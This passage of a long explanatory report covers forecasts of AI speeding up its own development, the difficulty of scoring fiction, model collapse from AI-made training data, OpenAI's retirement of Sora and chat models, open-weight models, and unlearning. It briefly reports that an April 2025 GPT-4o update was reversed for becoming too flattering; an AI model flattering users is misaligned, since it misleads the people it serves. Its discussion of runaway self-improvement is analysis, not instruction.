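The figures cover different companies and periods, but they shrink as what they measure gets closer to finished research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the code figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. The staff estimate, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, came partly from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR treated it as very weak evidence. Naam's side of the argument looks stronger here, because 9% is too high if engineers overstate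 their own speed-up.

Naam also argues that adding more agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) helps less than some forecasts of runaway progress assume. Those forecasts expect a data centre full of AI researchers to make discoveries roughly in proportion to their number. Naam cites an illustrative model in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and another, by Chan and colleagues, in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. He says experiments with larger teams of agents show much smaller gains. Extra agents finish many separate problems sooner but add little to a team's ability to solve harder ones.

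He illustrates the difference with power laws, in which output grows as input raised to some exponent. At an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes 4 times the input. At 0.2 it takes 32 times, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. OpenAI's figures correspond to an exponent of about 0.1 if the extra tokens explain all the extra experiments. These figures may understate the benefit, since good AI help might let a researcher run better experiments as well as more of them.

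The obvious counterexample is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics that OpenAI says about 10,000 agents solved in an 88-hour run. Naam answers that the number of agents doesn't measure how much each one added, and nobody has published what 100 would have achieved. He also admits that the experimental data are sparse and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

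People who expect faster progress rely more on the trend. thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's estimate that AI research at Anthropic could be nearly fully automated by the end of 2027. METR saw no shortage of ideas, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted much of that analysis.

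AI can keep improving without a runaway feedback loop. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is unsure whether an intelligence explosion will happen but expects rapid improvement either way. Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can partly offset the rising cost of data and chips.

### Tasks that a program can check, and taste

METR's estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which Chan and Huamani define in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as tasks that a program or a language model can grade. They add that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. This limit matters a great deal for stories and pictures.

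A task is checkable if someone can tell quickly, easily and reliably whether an attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning needs clear results like those from computer code, which either passes its tests or fails them. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that reinforcement learning had reached expert human reliability "given the right feedback loop". He thought this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics.

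Judging prose is much slower. If readers prefer one passage to another by 58 to 42, as the experts did with Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned prose, it takes about 150 votes to put a tie outside the margin of error. A training run would need judgments on a huge number of passages. Experts and general readers also vote differently, so there may be no single right answer for a model to learn.

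AI is useful for AI research partly because much of that research can be checked. An agent can try hundreds of small changes to a training program overnight and keep the ones that lower the prediction error. The agent would need a reliable score for fiction to improve a model's fiction in the same way, and AI judges as generous as the one Tutone and colleagues tested can't provide one.

Developers can use an imperfect score, but training will then push the model towards whatever the score rewards, much as image generators trained on a reward can end up producing nearly the same picture every time. Faster research into reward training could make this happen sooner if the reward doesn't improve.

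Cunningham and colleagues allow for a split of this kind, distinguishing narrow abilities, such as finding more efficient ways to train models, from the broad abilities that most other work requires. The loop only needs the narrow ones, so AI could become very good at improving AI while its novels stay much the same. They also list "lack of taste" among the things that could hold back AI research, since someone has to decide which ideas are worth the compute. Better judgement of research ideas might not carry over to fiction, but in both cases a developer has to teach a model to recognise promising work before any test can confirm its value.

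Cheaper computing can still improve creative work by allowing more drafts and more fine-tuning. Developers can also teach style from examples, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with individual authors' books, which requires no judge during training. It is unclear whether a model trained this way can surpass the writers it learns from.

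## Whether training on AI-made material makes models worse

A model's quality depends on its training examples, and earlier models now produce some of them. People post AI-made stories, pictures and songs online, where developers collect much of their training data. Researchers call this material synthetic data. If each generation of models learns from the output of the last, errors and omissions can build up, a process researchers call model collapse. A severe enough collapse could make new models less capable than earlier ones.

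### How rare cases disappear

*RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a die to explain the basic problem. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and never gets a 2. If they make a new die whose odds match those ten rolls, it will never land on 2, and neither will any die modelled on it. Ten rolls have about a 16% chance of missing the 2 and about a 73% chance of missing at least one face. Rare outcomes vanish first because a sample is most likely to miss them.

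Words can be lost in the same way. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, studied an idealised model that learns only how often each word occurs. Each new model trains on a text of fixed length that the previous model generated. If a word occurs m times in the original text, its chance of surviving k rounds is at least 1 − e^(−m/k). A word that occurred 50 times has at least a 99% chance of lasting ten rounds. For a word that occurred once, the guaranteed minimum is only about 10%.

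Variety can shrink even if no particular outcome disappears. Take the heights of 100 people and fit a bell curve to them by calculating their mean and their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Draw 100 new heights from that curve, fit another curve to those, and keep going. The fitted curve tends to be slightly too narrow, because a sample's mean lies closer to its own points than the true mean does. With 100 points, the expected variance falls by 1% each time, so after g generations

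expected variance = 0.99^g × original variance

That leaves about 90% after ten generations and 37% after 100.

Statisticians often correct for the narrowness by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance, as Suresh and colleagues did. The expected variance then stays level because a few chains of models become very wide, but a typical chain still narrows to a little over a third of its original variance after 100 generations. A variance that falls by 10% and then rises by 10% ends up at 99% of where it began, so random ups and downs pull most chains towards zero.

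More data slows these losses. With a million points instead of 100, the expected variance falls by 0.0001% per generation. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a well-fitted model trained on a large sample would take a very long time to collapse.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found damage much sooner in the study that made the problem famous, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which improved its perplexity from 115 to 34 (lower is better). They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They fine-tuned the next model on this generated text, which was as large as the original collection. They repeated the process for several generations and ran the whole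 experiment five times.

Perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points in later models trained without any of the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues put a random 10% of the original articles back in each round, performance fell only slightly. They also asked the models to continue a passage about medieval church towers. The first model wrote about churches but muddled the dates. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

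Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They also tested whether repetitive phrases caused the collapse by penalising repetition during generation. This made the later models worse, with about double the original perplexity.

Nine generations are probably too few for sampling error alone to explain the damage. Shumailov and colleagues also name two other sources of error. A network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and its training may not find the best fit even when one exists. They generated the text with beam search, which keeps several likely continuations and picks the most probable overall. This discards unusual wording in every round and probably made the damage worse. Their experiment therefore shows what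 happens to a small model trained on unusually narrow data, and a developer with more data and better sampling should expect slower damage.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

The *Nature* experiment also discarded most or all of the original text after the first round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that this is unrealistic because the original text is still available when developers train new models. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size for training the next. The error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to everything collected so far.

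They explain the difference with a linear model, the kind that fits a straight line to data. Suppose each round adds the same number of data points, with the same amount of random noise. Let C be the error of the first model, which trained only on real data. The errors of the nth model are then

replacing: C × n

adding: C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

In round i, the new batch makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the fitted line 1/i as much as it would on its own. The error is a squared distance, so the noise adds only 1/i² as much to it. The sum of these 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, over any number of rounds.

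| Generation | Error if new data replaces old | Error if new data is added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The volume of data explains only part of the difference. If developers discard the original data but generate ever larger synthetic collections, the error in the linear model still grows without limit, though slowly. Keeping the original data prevents this.

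Error can increase even when it is bounded. In the table, the hundredth model has 63% more error than the first, and no round adds new human work. The result was also weaker for pictures. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces, adding data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared. Those details may be what distinguishes one portrait from another.

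### Eight definitions of collapse

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Under some, a model collapses when its average error on real data rises, whether by any amount, catastrophically or without limit. Under others, it collapses when it loses variety, loses or blurs together some kinds of data, forgets rare cases or invents things that never occur in real data. Under another, it collapses when the scaling law changes so that extra data helps less than it used to.

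Researchers disagree on what counts as model collapse. In one experiment on an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that adding data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, since developers keep adding data and filtering it better. They do expect models to lose some rare material, though they don't know how much or how fast. The distinction matters for creative ability because average error depends mostly on common material. A model could stop producing strange stories altogether while its average error barely changed. Schaeffer is also a lead author on the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so this review is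 not neutral.

They also estimate how long total collapse would take. In a simple model like the die, the expected number of rounds is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of its variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they say, people could train trillions of models before noticing collapse. The calculation assumes every model learns its data perfectly, so it rules out collapse through sampling luck but doesn't account for the learning errors that probably caused most of the degradation in the *Nature* experiment.

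The most alarming recent claims often use the scaling definition of model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop further data from improving a model. A model that no longer improves with more data can still be better than all its predecessors.

### What the 2026 experiments add

In practice, training collections keep receiving new human work mixed with unlabelled AI work. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed this case with bell curves. They proved that the fitted curve still converges on the true one if a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small. The real data corrects the estimate, and the AI-made data then improves as the model does. The fitted curve also converges if the real share shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough.

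How fast the error in the mean falls depends heavily on how much of each batch is AI-made. If the share is less than half, the error falls at the same rate as with purely human data, but stays higher. Above half, it falls much more slowly. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data when 75% of each batch is AI-made, 32 times as much at 90%, and about 10^15 times as much at 99%, where a model would in practice stop improving.

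Turgeman and Tirer then tested image generators on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They started with 5,000 real images and added 5,000 in each of eight further rounds. The scores below measure the statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The first model scored 33.8.

| AI-made share of each new batch | Final score | Score if the developer could remove all AI images |
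|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 75% | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Every mixture that included new real pictures beat the starting model. But at 75% AI images, most of the possible improvement was lost, and a perfect detector of AI images would have recovered much of it. The researchers ran each mixture only once, but the gaps are far larger than the differences of about 0.5 between repeated runs.

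Image models trained without real data can degrade very quickly. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) trained each new model from scratch using only pictures made by the previous one. When they started with varied photographs, most objects became unrecognisable within five rounds, and the pictures turned into textures and blobs of colour. Handwritten digits stayed legible but became repetitive. They compare the process to Alvin Lucier's 1969 composition *I Am Sitting in a Room*, in which he re-recorded a tape of his own speech until only the resonance of the room was left. Varied material seems to degrade the most, which is a concern for creative work.

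Collapse can also be hard to see. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained a generator of clothing pictures for six rounds on a mixture of real images and its own output, some of which they deliberately distorted. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the resulting pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The distortion had made pictures of bags look less like bags and caused the classifier to label other items as bags. The experiment was tiny, with only 128 training examples per round, but it shows why counting the pictures in each category isn't enough to detect a loss.

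### How much is AI-made, and what developers do about it

It is hard to determine whether AI already makes more than half of new online material. A survey would need to tell human work from AI work reliably, which Turgeman and Tirer describe as an unsolved problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues' detector missed nearly all the prose from fine-tuned models, so a survey based on it could badly undercount AI writing.

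Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's output is roughly a thousandth of all the words humanity produces each day, based on a February 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The estimate covers only one company's text and is well over two years old. It is also a poor guide to how much of the web is AI-made, because people publish only a small part of what they say and write, and many chatbot answers stay private. AI could account for half of newly published text long before it produced half of all words.

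Developers can protect their models by keeping data from when people wrote nearly everything online, which Schaeffer and colleagues say the leading laboratories already have. They can also filter new material by quality or try to trace its origin. Turgeman and Tirer cite work by Drayson and colleagues in which detecting machine-generated text substantially reduced collapse. But developers may struggle to tell whether a particular collection needs cleaning. *SynthSentry* (2026), which tackles that problem for language models, notes that earlier studies of collapse offered no way to judge an unlabelled collection.

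Developers also use synthetic data on purpose. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives two common reasons, a shortage of real data and distillation. The children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as "real" data were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that earlier studies of mixing real and synthetic data disagree. In some settings a little synthetic data did serious harm, and in others judicious use helped.

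Selection probably explains part of the difference. Most of the collapse experiments fed a model's output back without checking it. A program that keeps only correct solutions to mathematics problems adds information the model didn't reliably have, so the next model can learn from the previous model's best work. Stories have no such check, and if a person or an AI judge keeps choosing the same kind of story, selection will narrow the data further.

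### Why saved models do not decay

Training a new model on bad data doesn't change the old model's saved weights. If the new model turns out worse, its developer can keep offering the old one and train again on an earlier dataset. Even repeated collapse could therefore help lower the frontier only if people also lost or deleted the better weights.

Shumailov and colleagues call the defects irreversible, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. This may be true of a chain of models that learns only from its own output, but a company with backups can recover. As *Model Collapse* (2026) points out, researchers have so far seen collapse mainly in experiments.

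A saved model can still give worse answers if it relies on outside material. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, and *RAG Collapse* reports that answers collapse when a model retrieves documents it wrote itself. The weights don't change in that case, and the operator can restrict the search to better sources or turn it off.

The lasting harm would be slower improvement, and it would affect some developers more than others. Shumailov and colleagues and Vats and colleagues both expect developers who trained early, on cleaner data, to have an advantage. A newcomer with only the open web of the 2030s to train on might need many times more data to make an equally good model, even with the same published methods.

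## Models that are switched off and models that are copied

Bad training data cannot harm weights that a company has already saved, but the company can stop running them. Everyone who used the hosted model then loses it on the same day, even if the company keeps the file. OpenAI stopped running its video generator and several chat models in 2025 and 2026. But people kept using a 2022 image model after its publisher deleted the official copy, because they had already downloaded the weights.

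### Sora, from launch to closure

OpenAI presented the first Sora model, which turned written descriptions into short videos, in February 2024. Paying ChatGPT customers in the United States and most other markets got it on 9 December 2024. According to *Sora UK 2026* (Gray, 2026), it reached Britain and the European Union on 28 February 2025.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a second version on 30 September 2025, with speech and sound effects that matched the picture. It came with a new app, at first only for invited iPhone users in the United States and Canada. OpenAI hoped to build a social network for AI-made video around the app, which reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Some users put dead celebrities such as Michael Jackson into absurd scenes. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports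 that OpenAI restricted these videos only after family estates and an actors' union protested.

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. By then the public was already losing interest. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cites a 32% fall in new downloads between November and December. Three months later OpenAI gave up the product altogether:

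| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 March | OpenAI announced the closure, and the Disney agreement collapsed |
| 26 April | The app and website closed in every country |
| Late June | Microsoft removed Sora from its Copilot office assistant |
| 24 September | The API closed (the connection through which other companies' software used Sora) |

The last step went ahead as planned. OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, now opens with a notice that the API is gone and has no one-to-one replacement.

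OpenAI's stated reason was compute. A spokesperson told Engadget that demand for compute was growing and that the Sora team would turn to simulating the physical world for robotics research. The Russian business site Инк, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that OpenAI was falling behind Anthropic among business customers and needed the chips for its next model. It puts Sora's losses at about $1 million a day. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) repeats a *Forbes* estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos. Both figures could be right only if Sora earned about $14 million a day, which is implausible, so at least one is probably well off. Both suggest that each video cost more than it brought in.

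The *Journal* reports that Disney's executives learned of Sora's shutdown less than an hour before the public did. According to Axios, no money had changed hands. The signed agreement with one of the world's largest entertainment companies therefore did not protect Sora's users.

### What Sora's users lost

The best available AI video probably did not get worse when Sora closed. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that industry sources told *The Verge* Sora had been lagging behind competing models. In October 2026 Gray found six rival generators that still accepted sign-ups from Britain: Google's Gemini, Runway, Kling, Luma Dream Machine, Hailuo and Pika. Xataka's *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo* reports that AI video apps, led by Chinese ones, grew rapidly after Sora closed.

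Users did lose their way of working. Film-makers could upload a few seconds of a non-human character to Sora, which kept its appearance across later shots. Sora could also extend a finished clip by up to 20 seconds at a time, to a maximum of two minutes. The stored characters were entries in OpenAI's database, so users could not move them to a rival's service. The makers of *Critterz* had to rebuild their film for a similar reason, even though other video models were available.

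Their finished videos were at risk too. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company will permanently delete users' data after any final export period. The export button still worked in October. OpenAI cannot delete copies that people had already posted elsewhere. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a non-profit that fights deceptive AI, told *The Verge* that six months of Sora had made people unsure of what they were seeing, and that closing the app would not undo this.

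OpenAI seems to have kept the model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays a report of 12 October that OpenAI was discussing access to Sora with a start-up whose founders include the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who had led Sora's research. It was unclear whether the start-up would receive the weights. A deal would restore the ability only to the start-up's customers, on the start-up's terms. The start-up also plans to train its own video models, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*, so Peebles took the skill of making them with him when he left OpenAI.

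### Chat models that last for months

Sora was an expensive sideline. OpenAI retires its main chat models as well, usually because it has a newer one to offer.

| Model | Retirement date in ChatGPT | Retirement date in the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | 14 July 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 | None announced by mid-November 2026 |

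OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice. It first removed the model when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, then brought it back after complaints. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as "creative ideation" and liked the model's warmth. It announced the final withdrawal in January 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If the total included people on free accounts, who could not select the model, the percentage understates demand among those who could. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave business customers until 3 April to stop using it in their customised chatbots.

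The intervals have since become very short. In early October, *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, complained that GPT-5.5 was leaving ChatGPT less than six months after its launch. OpenAI had told users to move to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. On 24 November, Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 would also be retired, and that its fans considered the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Users who had moved to GPT-5.6 Sol had to move again within weeks.

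Software companies that build on the API get more warning. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for image generators, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. It gave only three months' notice when it announced the end of GPT-4o's API versions on 14 October 2026, without explaining the shorter period. Some customers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity, which a large firm could perhaps afford but a novelist who liked brainstorming with GPT-4o could not.

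Image generators are retired similarly quickly. One version of OpenAI's image model is dated 16 December 2025, and OpenAI set its shutdown for 1 December 2026. The next version, from April 2026, is due to be shut down in February 2027.

### Whether the replacements write better

OpenAI says they do. In its January announcement, it credits user feedback on GPT-4o with better "support for creative ideation" in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. When it withdrew GPT-4.5 from the API, it recommended GPT-4.1 to developers by email, describing it as faster, cheaper and better on several benchmarks.

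Many developers disagreed. In *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, one wrote that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o in his tests but was far behind GPT-4.5. Another compared the change to a guitar maker confiscating a vintage instrument because a new model had scored higher on benchmarks. Several offered to pay more. After GPT-5 launched, a user in the same thread insisted that GPT-5 could not replace GPT-4.5 for writing. Nearly a year later, TechRadar's *OpenAI tourne discrètement la page GPT-4 dans ChatGPT* quoted someone who still considered GPT-4.5 the best model for prose.

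These complaints are weak evidence about quality. People who are happy with a new model rarely post in threads about missing the old one. The writers also knew which model they were using, and they had tuned their prompts to the old one over months. TechRadar suspects that many such arguments are more about a chatbot's personality than its ability.

The benchmarks that OpenAI cites are no better as a guide to prose. In Haase and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4o at choosing unrelated words, but GPT-4o narrowly led all the models tested at finding unusual uses for objects. GPT-4o's lead fits what its fans said they used it for, but the study predates every model in the GPT-5 series. Nobody appears to have published a blind comparison of stories by GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o with stories by the models that replaced them. Once GPT-4o leaves the API, outsiders will be able to run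 one only on texts that somebody has saved.

A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and reversed the change four days later because the model had become too flattering. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering. It also mistakenly shortened reasoning in the "Extended" setting, which people chose when they wanted more, and did not restore it until 4 February.

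### Stable Diffusion and the upgrade people refused

The British company Stability AI and its partners published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Runway, one of the partners, released version 1.5 that October. Users could download the weights in a file of a few gigabytes, run the model on a gaming computer, and fine-tune it on their own pictures.

Version 2.0 followed in November 2022 and disappointed many users. Earlier versions would imitate an artist named in the prompt, and the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski had become a favourite. His name had much less effect in version 2.0, mainly because Stability AI had changed the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers that steer the picture. Versions up to 1.5 used an encoder from OpenAI that had learned strong links between artists' names and their styles. Those links were weaker in the newly trained encoder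 used in version 2.0. Stability AI had also filtered sexual images out of the training data more strictly, which some users blamed for worse human figures.

This was a step back by the slogan's standard, since the newest model in the series could no longer do something the old one could. But the loss affected only people who upgraded. Many stayed with version 1.5 and kept adding their own fine-tuned styles to it for years. GPT-4o's users could not keep their model, because it ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI replaced it.

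In August 2024 Runway deleted its official repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the website where most developers share models. Programs that fetched the file from that address stopped working until their owners changed a line of code. Other people put their copies online, and these worked exactly as the original had, so the deletion did not help artists who objected to the imitation of their styles. Copying lets users keep a model after its publisher withdraws it, but it also preserves abilities that other people want removed.

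### How far behind the downloadable models are

Copying only preserves models that somebody has published. If every AI company closed, generative AI would be set back by however far open-weight models trail the hosted ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had taken about three months, on average, to match the frontier score on its Capabilities Index. That average covers several years, and the delay for any one release can be much longer.

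On creative tests, which the index does not cover, there has sometimes been no gap. The open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B outscored OpenAI's hosted models on Haase and colleagues' word test, and DeepSeek-V3, also open-weight, outscored them on Hou and colleagues' tasks. Both comparisons date from 2025 and leave out video, where most well-known services are hosted.

A downloaded file is useful only on a machine with enough fast memory to hold it. The requirement is roughly

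memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. Users can round the weights to 4 bits, which cuts the memory they need to a quarter and reduces quality modestly.

| Open-weight text model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | about 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB |
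| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | about 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |

A model needs slightly more memory than these figures while it runs, and the best gaming graphics cards have 24 to 32 gigabytes. A good laptop can therefore run the first model, and a gaming computer can run the second. Llama 3.3 needs two graphics cards or a desktop computer with a lot of shared memory. Almost no household could run DeepSeek-V3, but a university or a small company could. OpenAI retires hosted models every few months, but it cannot recall the two gpt-oss models it published in August 2025.

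Image generators are smaller. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about a billion weights and fits on an old graphics card. Video generators need more memory than their weights take up, because the computer has to hold many frames at once. The smaller version of Wan 2.1, which the Chinese company Alibaba published in February 2025, has only 1.3 billion weights but needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, and a top gaming card at the time took around four minutes to make five seconds of low-resolution video.

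In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best model a single gaming graphics card could run matched the best models available 6 to 12 months earlier. If all hosted models vanished, people running models on their own computers would lose about a year of progress in text, and probably more in video.

### Cheaper tokens and dearer answers

Falling prices should make lost abilities easier to replace. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the test and the score. Even at the slowest rate, a $100 job would cost about $11 a year later.

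These prices are for a fixed number of tokens, and newer models tend to use more of them:

cost of a task = price per token × tokens used

If the price per token falls to a tenth but the new model writes 20 times as many tokens while it reasons, the task costs twice as much. Stanford HAI's electricity estimates for GPT-5's reasoning settings show the same effect within one model. 新智元 makes this complaint about GPT-5.5, which users valued for using few tokens. Moving them to a newer model that reasons for longer could raise their bills even if they didn't want cleverer answers.

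The price of last year's ability falls quickly, even as the price of completing a task with this year's best model may stay level or rise. People who were happy with last year's ability benefit from the lower price only if a company still sells it. Any hosting company can offer the same open-weight model, and competition pushes the price down. When the weights aren't public, the developer is usually the only seller, which is why the forum users' offers to pay more for GPT-4.5 came to nothing.

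### What one company can end

| How people get the ability | Who can end it | What they can fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | Its developer | Rivals with similar abilities, in a different style |
| Their own fine-tuned version of a hosted model | The developer of the underlying model | The training examples, if they kept them |
| An open-weight model on a company's servers | That company, for its own customers | The same model from another host |
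| An open-weight model on their own machine | Nobody at a distance | The file itself |

The loss of fine-tuned versions of hosted models is the easiest to overlook. OpenAI shuts them down together with the model they are based on, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining customers will no longer be able to create new ones through its self-service system. Chakrabarty and colleagues' best imitations of living authors came from fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o. Any of those copies that still run on OpenAI's API will stop working on 14 January 2027. The researchers could train an open-weight model on the same books, but they would have to repeat the experiment to find out whether expert readers still preferred the result.

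A single company can withdraw a model and its particular voice, end any project that depends on the company's tools, and take away the last few months of progress if no one else has them. It can also stop publishing weights, so people who have the old files get no newer versions. Nobody can take back the ability to write competent short fiction, list unusual uses for a brick, imitate a well-known illustrator or produce a few seconds of rough video, because models that can do these things are on too many private disks. A court can order a company to delete a model, but the order binds only the holders the court can identify and reach.

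## Removing an ability from a model, and orders to destroy models

Deleting a model to remove one ability also removes all its others. A painter who objects to imitations of her work, for example, usually doesn't object to the model's unrelated pictures. Developers can try to remove a single ability by training a new model without certain data, by suppressing the ability with further training, or by filtering what a hosted service accepts and returns. The last two methods often leave much of the ability in place, so some regulators and rights holders have asked for the whole model to be deleted.

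### Training again without the data

The surest method is to remove the unwanted works from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. The new model cannot reproduce a book it was not trained on, but the developer has to pay for the whole training run again, which is very expensive for a leading model. Filtering the data costs far less. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter used less than 1% of the training compute, and they found no loss of unrelated skills.

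Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law suggests why removing some training text does little general damage. By that law, removing a tenth of Chinchilla's training text multiplies the data term by 0.9^−0.28, or about 1.03, which raises the loss from roughly 1.940 to 1.945. The formula doesn't account for differences in the text, though, and good novels may matter more to a model's fiction than their share of the tokens would suggest.

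Finding all the relevant training data is harder. A developer who deletes the Harry Potter novels still has reviews, plot summaries, quotations and fan fiction in the data, so the retrained model will probably know the characters and could write a passable new adventure for them. Retraining can also remove abilities by accident. Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 found that putting the artist Greg Rutkowski's name in a prompt had much less effect than before.

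### Unlearning a book

Unlearning is further training that suppresses something a model has already learned. The developer supplies a forget set, such as the Harry Potter novels, and usually a retain set of text that the model should still handle well. In a common version, training looks for the weights that minimise

w × (loss on the retain set) − (loss on the forget set)

The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model scores better when it predicts the novels badly. The number w sets how much the retained text counts.

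Unlearning takes very little computation. In an early attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich needed about one hour on a graphics processor to make Meta's model unlearn the Harry Potter novels, while Meta had used more than 184,000 such hours to pretrain it. The developer doesn't need the books. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes training on AI-written textbook chapters about Harry Potter, which worked better than excerpts from the novels.

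The same approach would suit a company that has already destroyed its copies.

The formula also shows how unlearning can ruin a model, because loss has no upper limit. If a model gives the right word of a novel a one-in-a-million chance, its loss on that word is 13.8. Cutting the chance to one in a billion raises the loss to 20.7, which unlearning still counts as an improvement. Training can therefore keep distorting the weights long after the model has lost the passage, and the model uses those same weights for everything else.

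*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) measured this on collections of news articles and books. Two methods that reverse the loss left the model unable to answer questions about the material it was supposed to keep, even though both included a term to protect that material. The paper's own method did much better on the books, as these scores out of 100 show:

| What the test measures | Score after unlearning |
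|---|---|
| Reciting the removed books word for word | 5.3 |
| Answering questions about the removed books | 28.6 |
| Answering questions about the material to keep | 62.5 |

The model had largely stopped reciting the books but retained some information about them. A separate test measures whether an outsider could tell that the books had been in the training data. A model trained without them would score 0, and this one scored −51, so clear traces of them remained.

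Other methods push the model less strongly as the text to be forgotten becomes less likely, which protects the model but may remove too little. *Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (2026) describes teaching invented characters to models that answer questions about pictures, then trying to make the models forget those characters. The strongest forgetting cut the larger model's fluency score to around 50. A gentler method kept the score at 72 but barely erased the characters.

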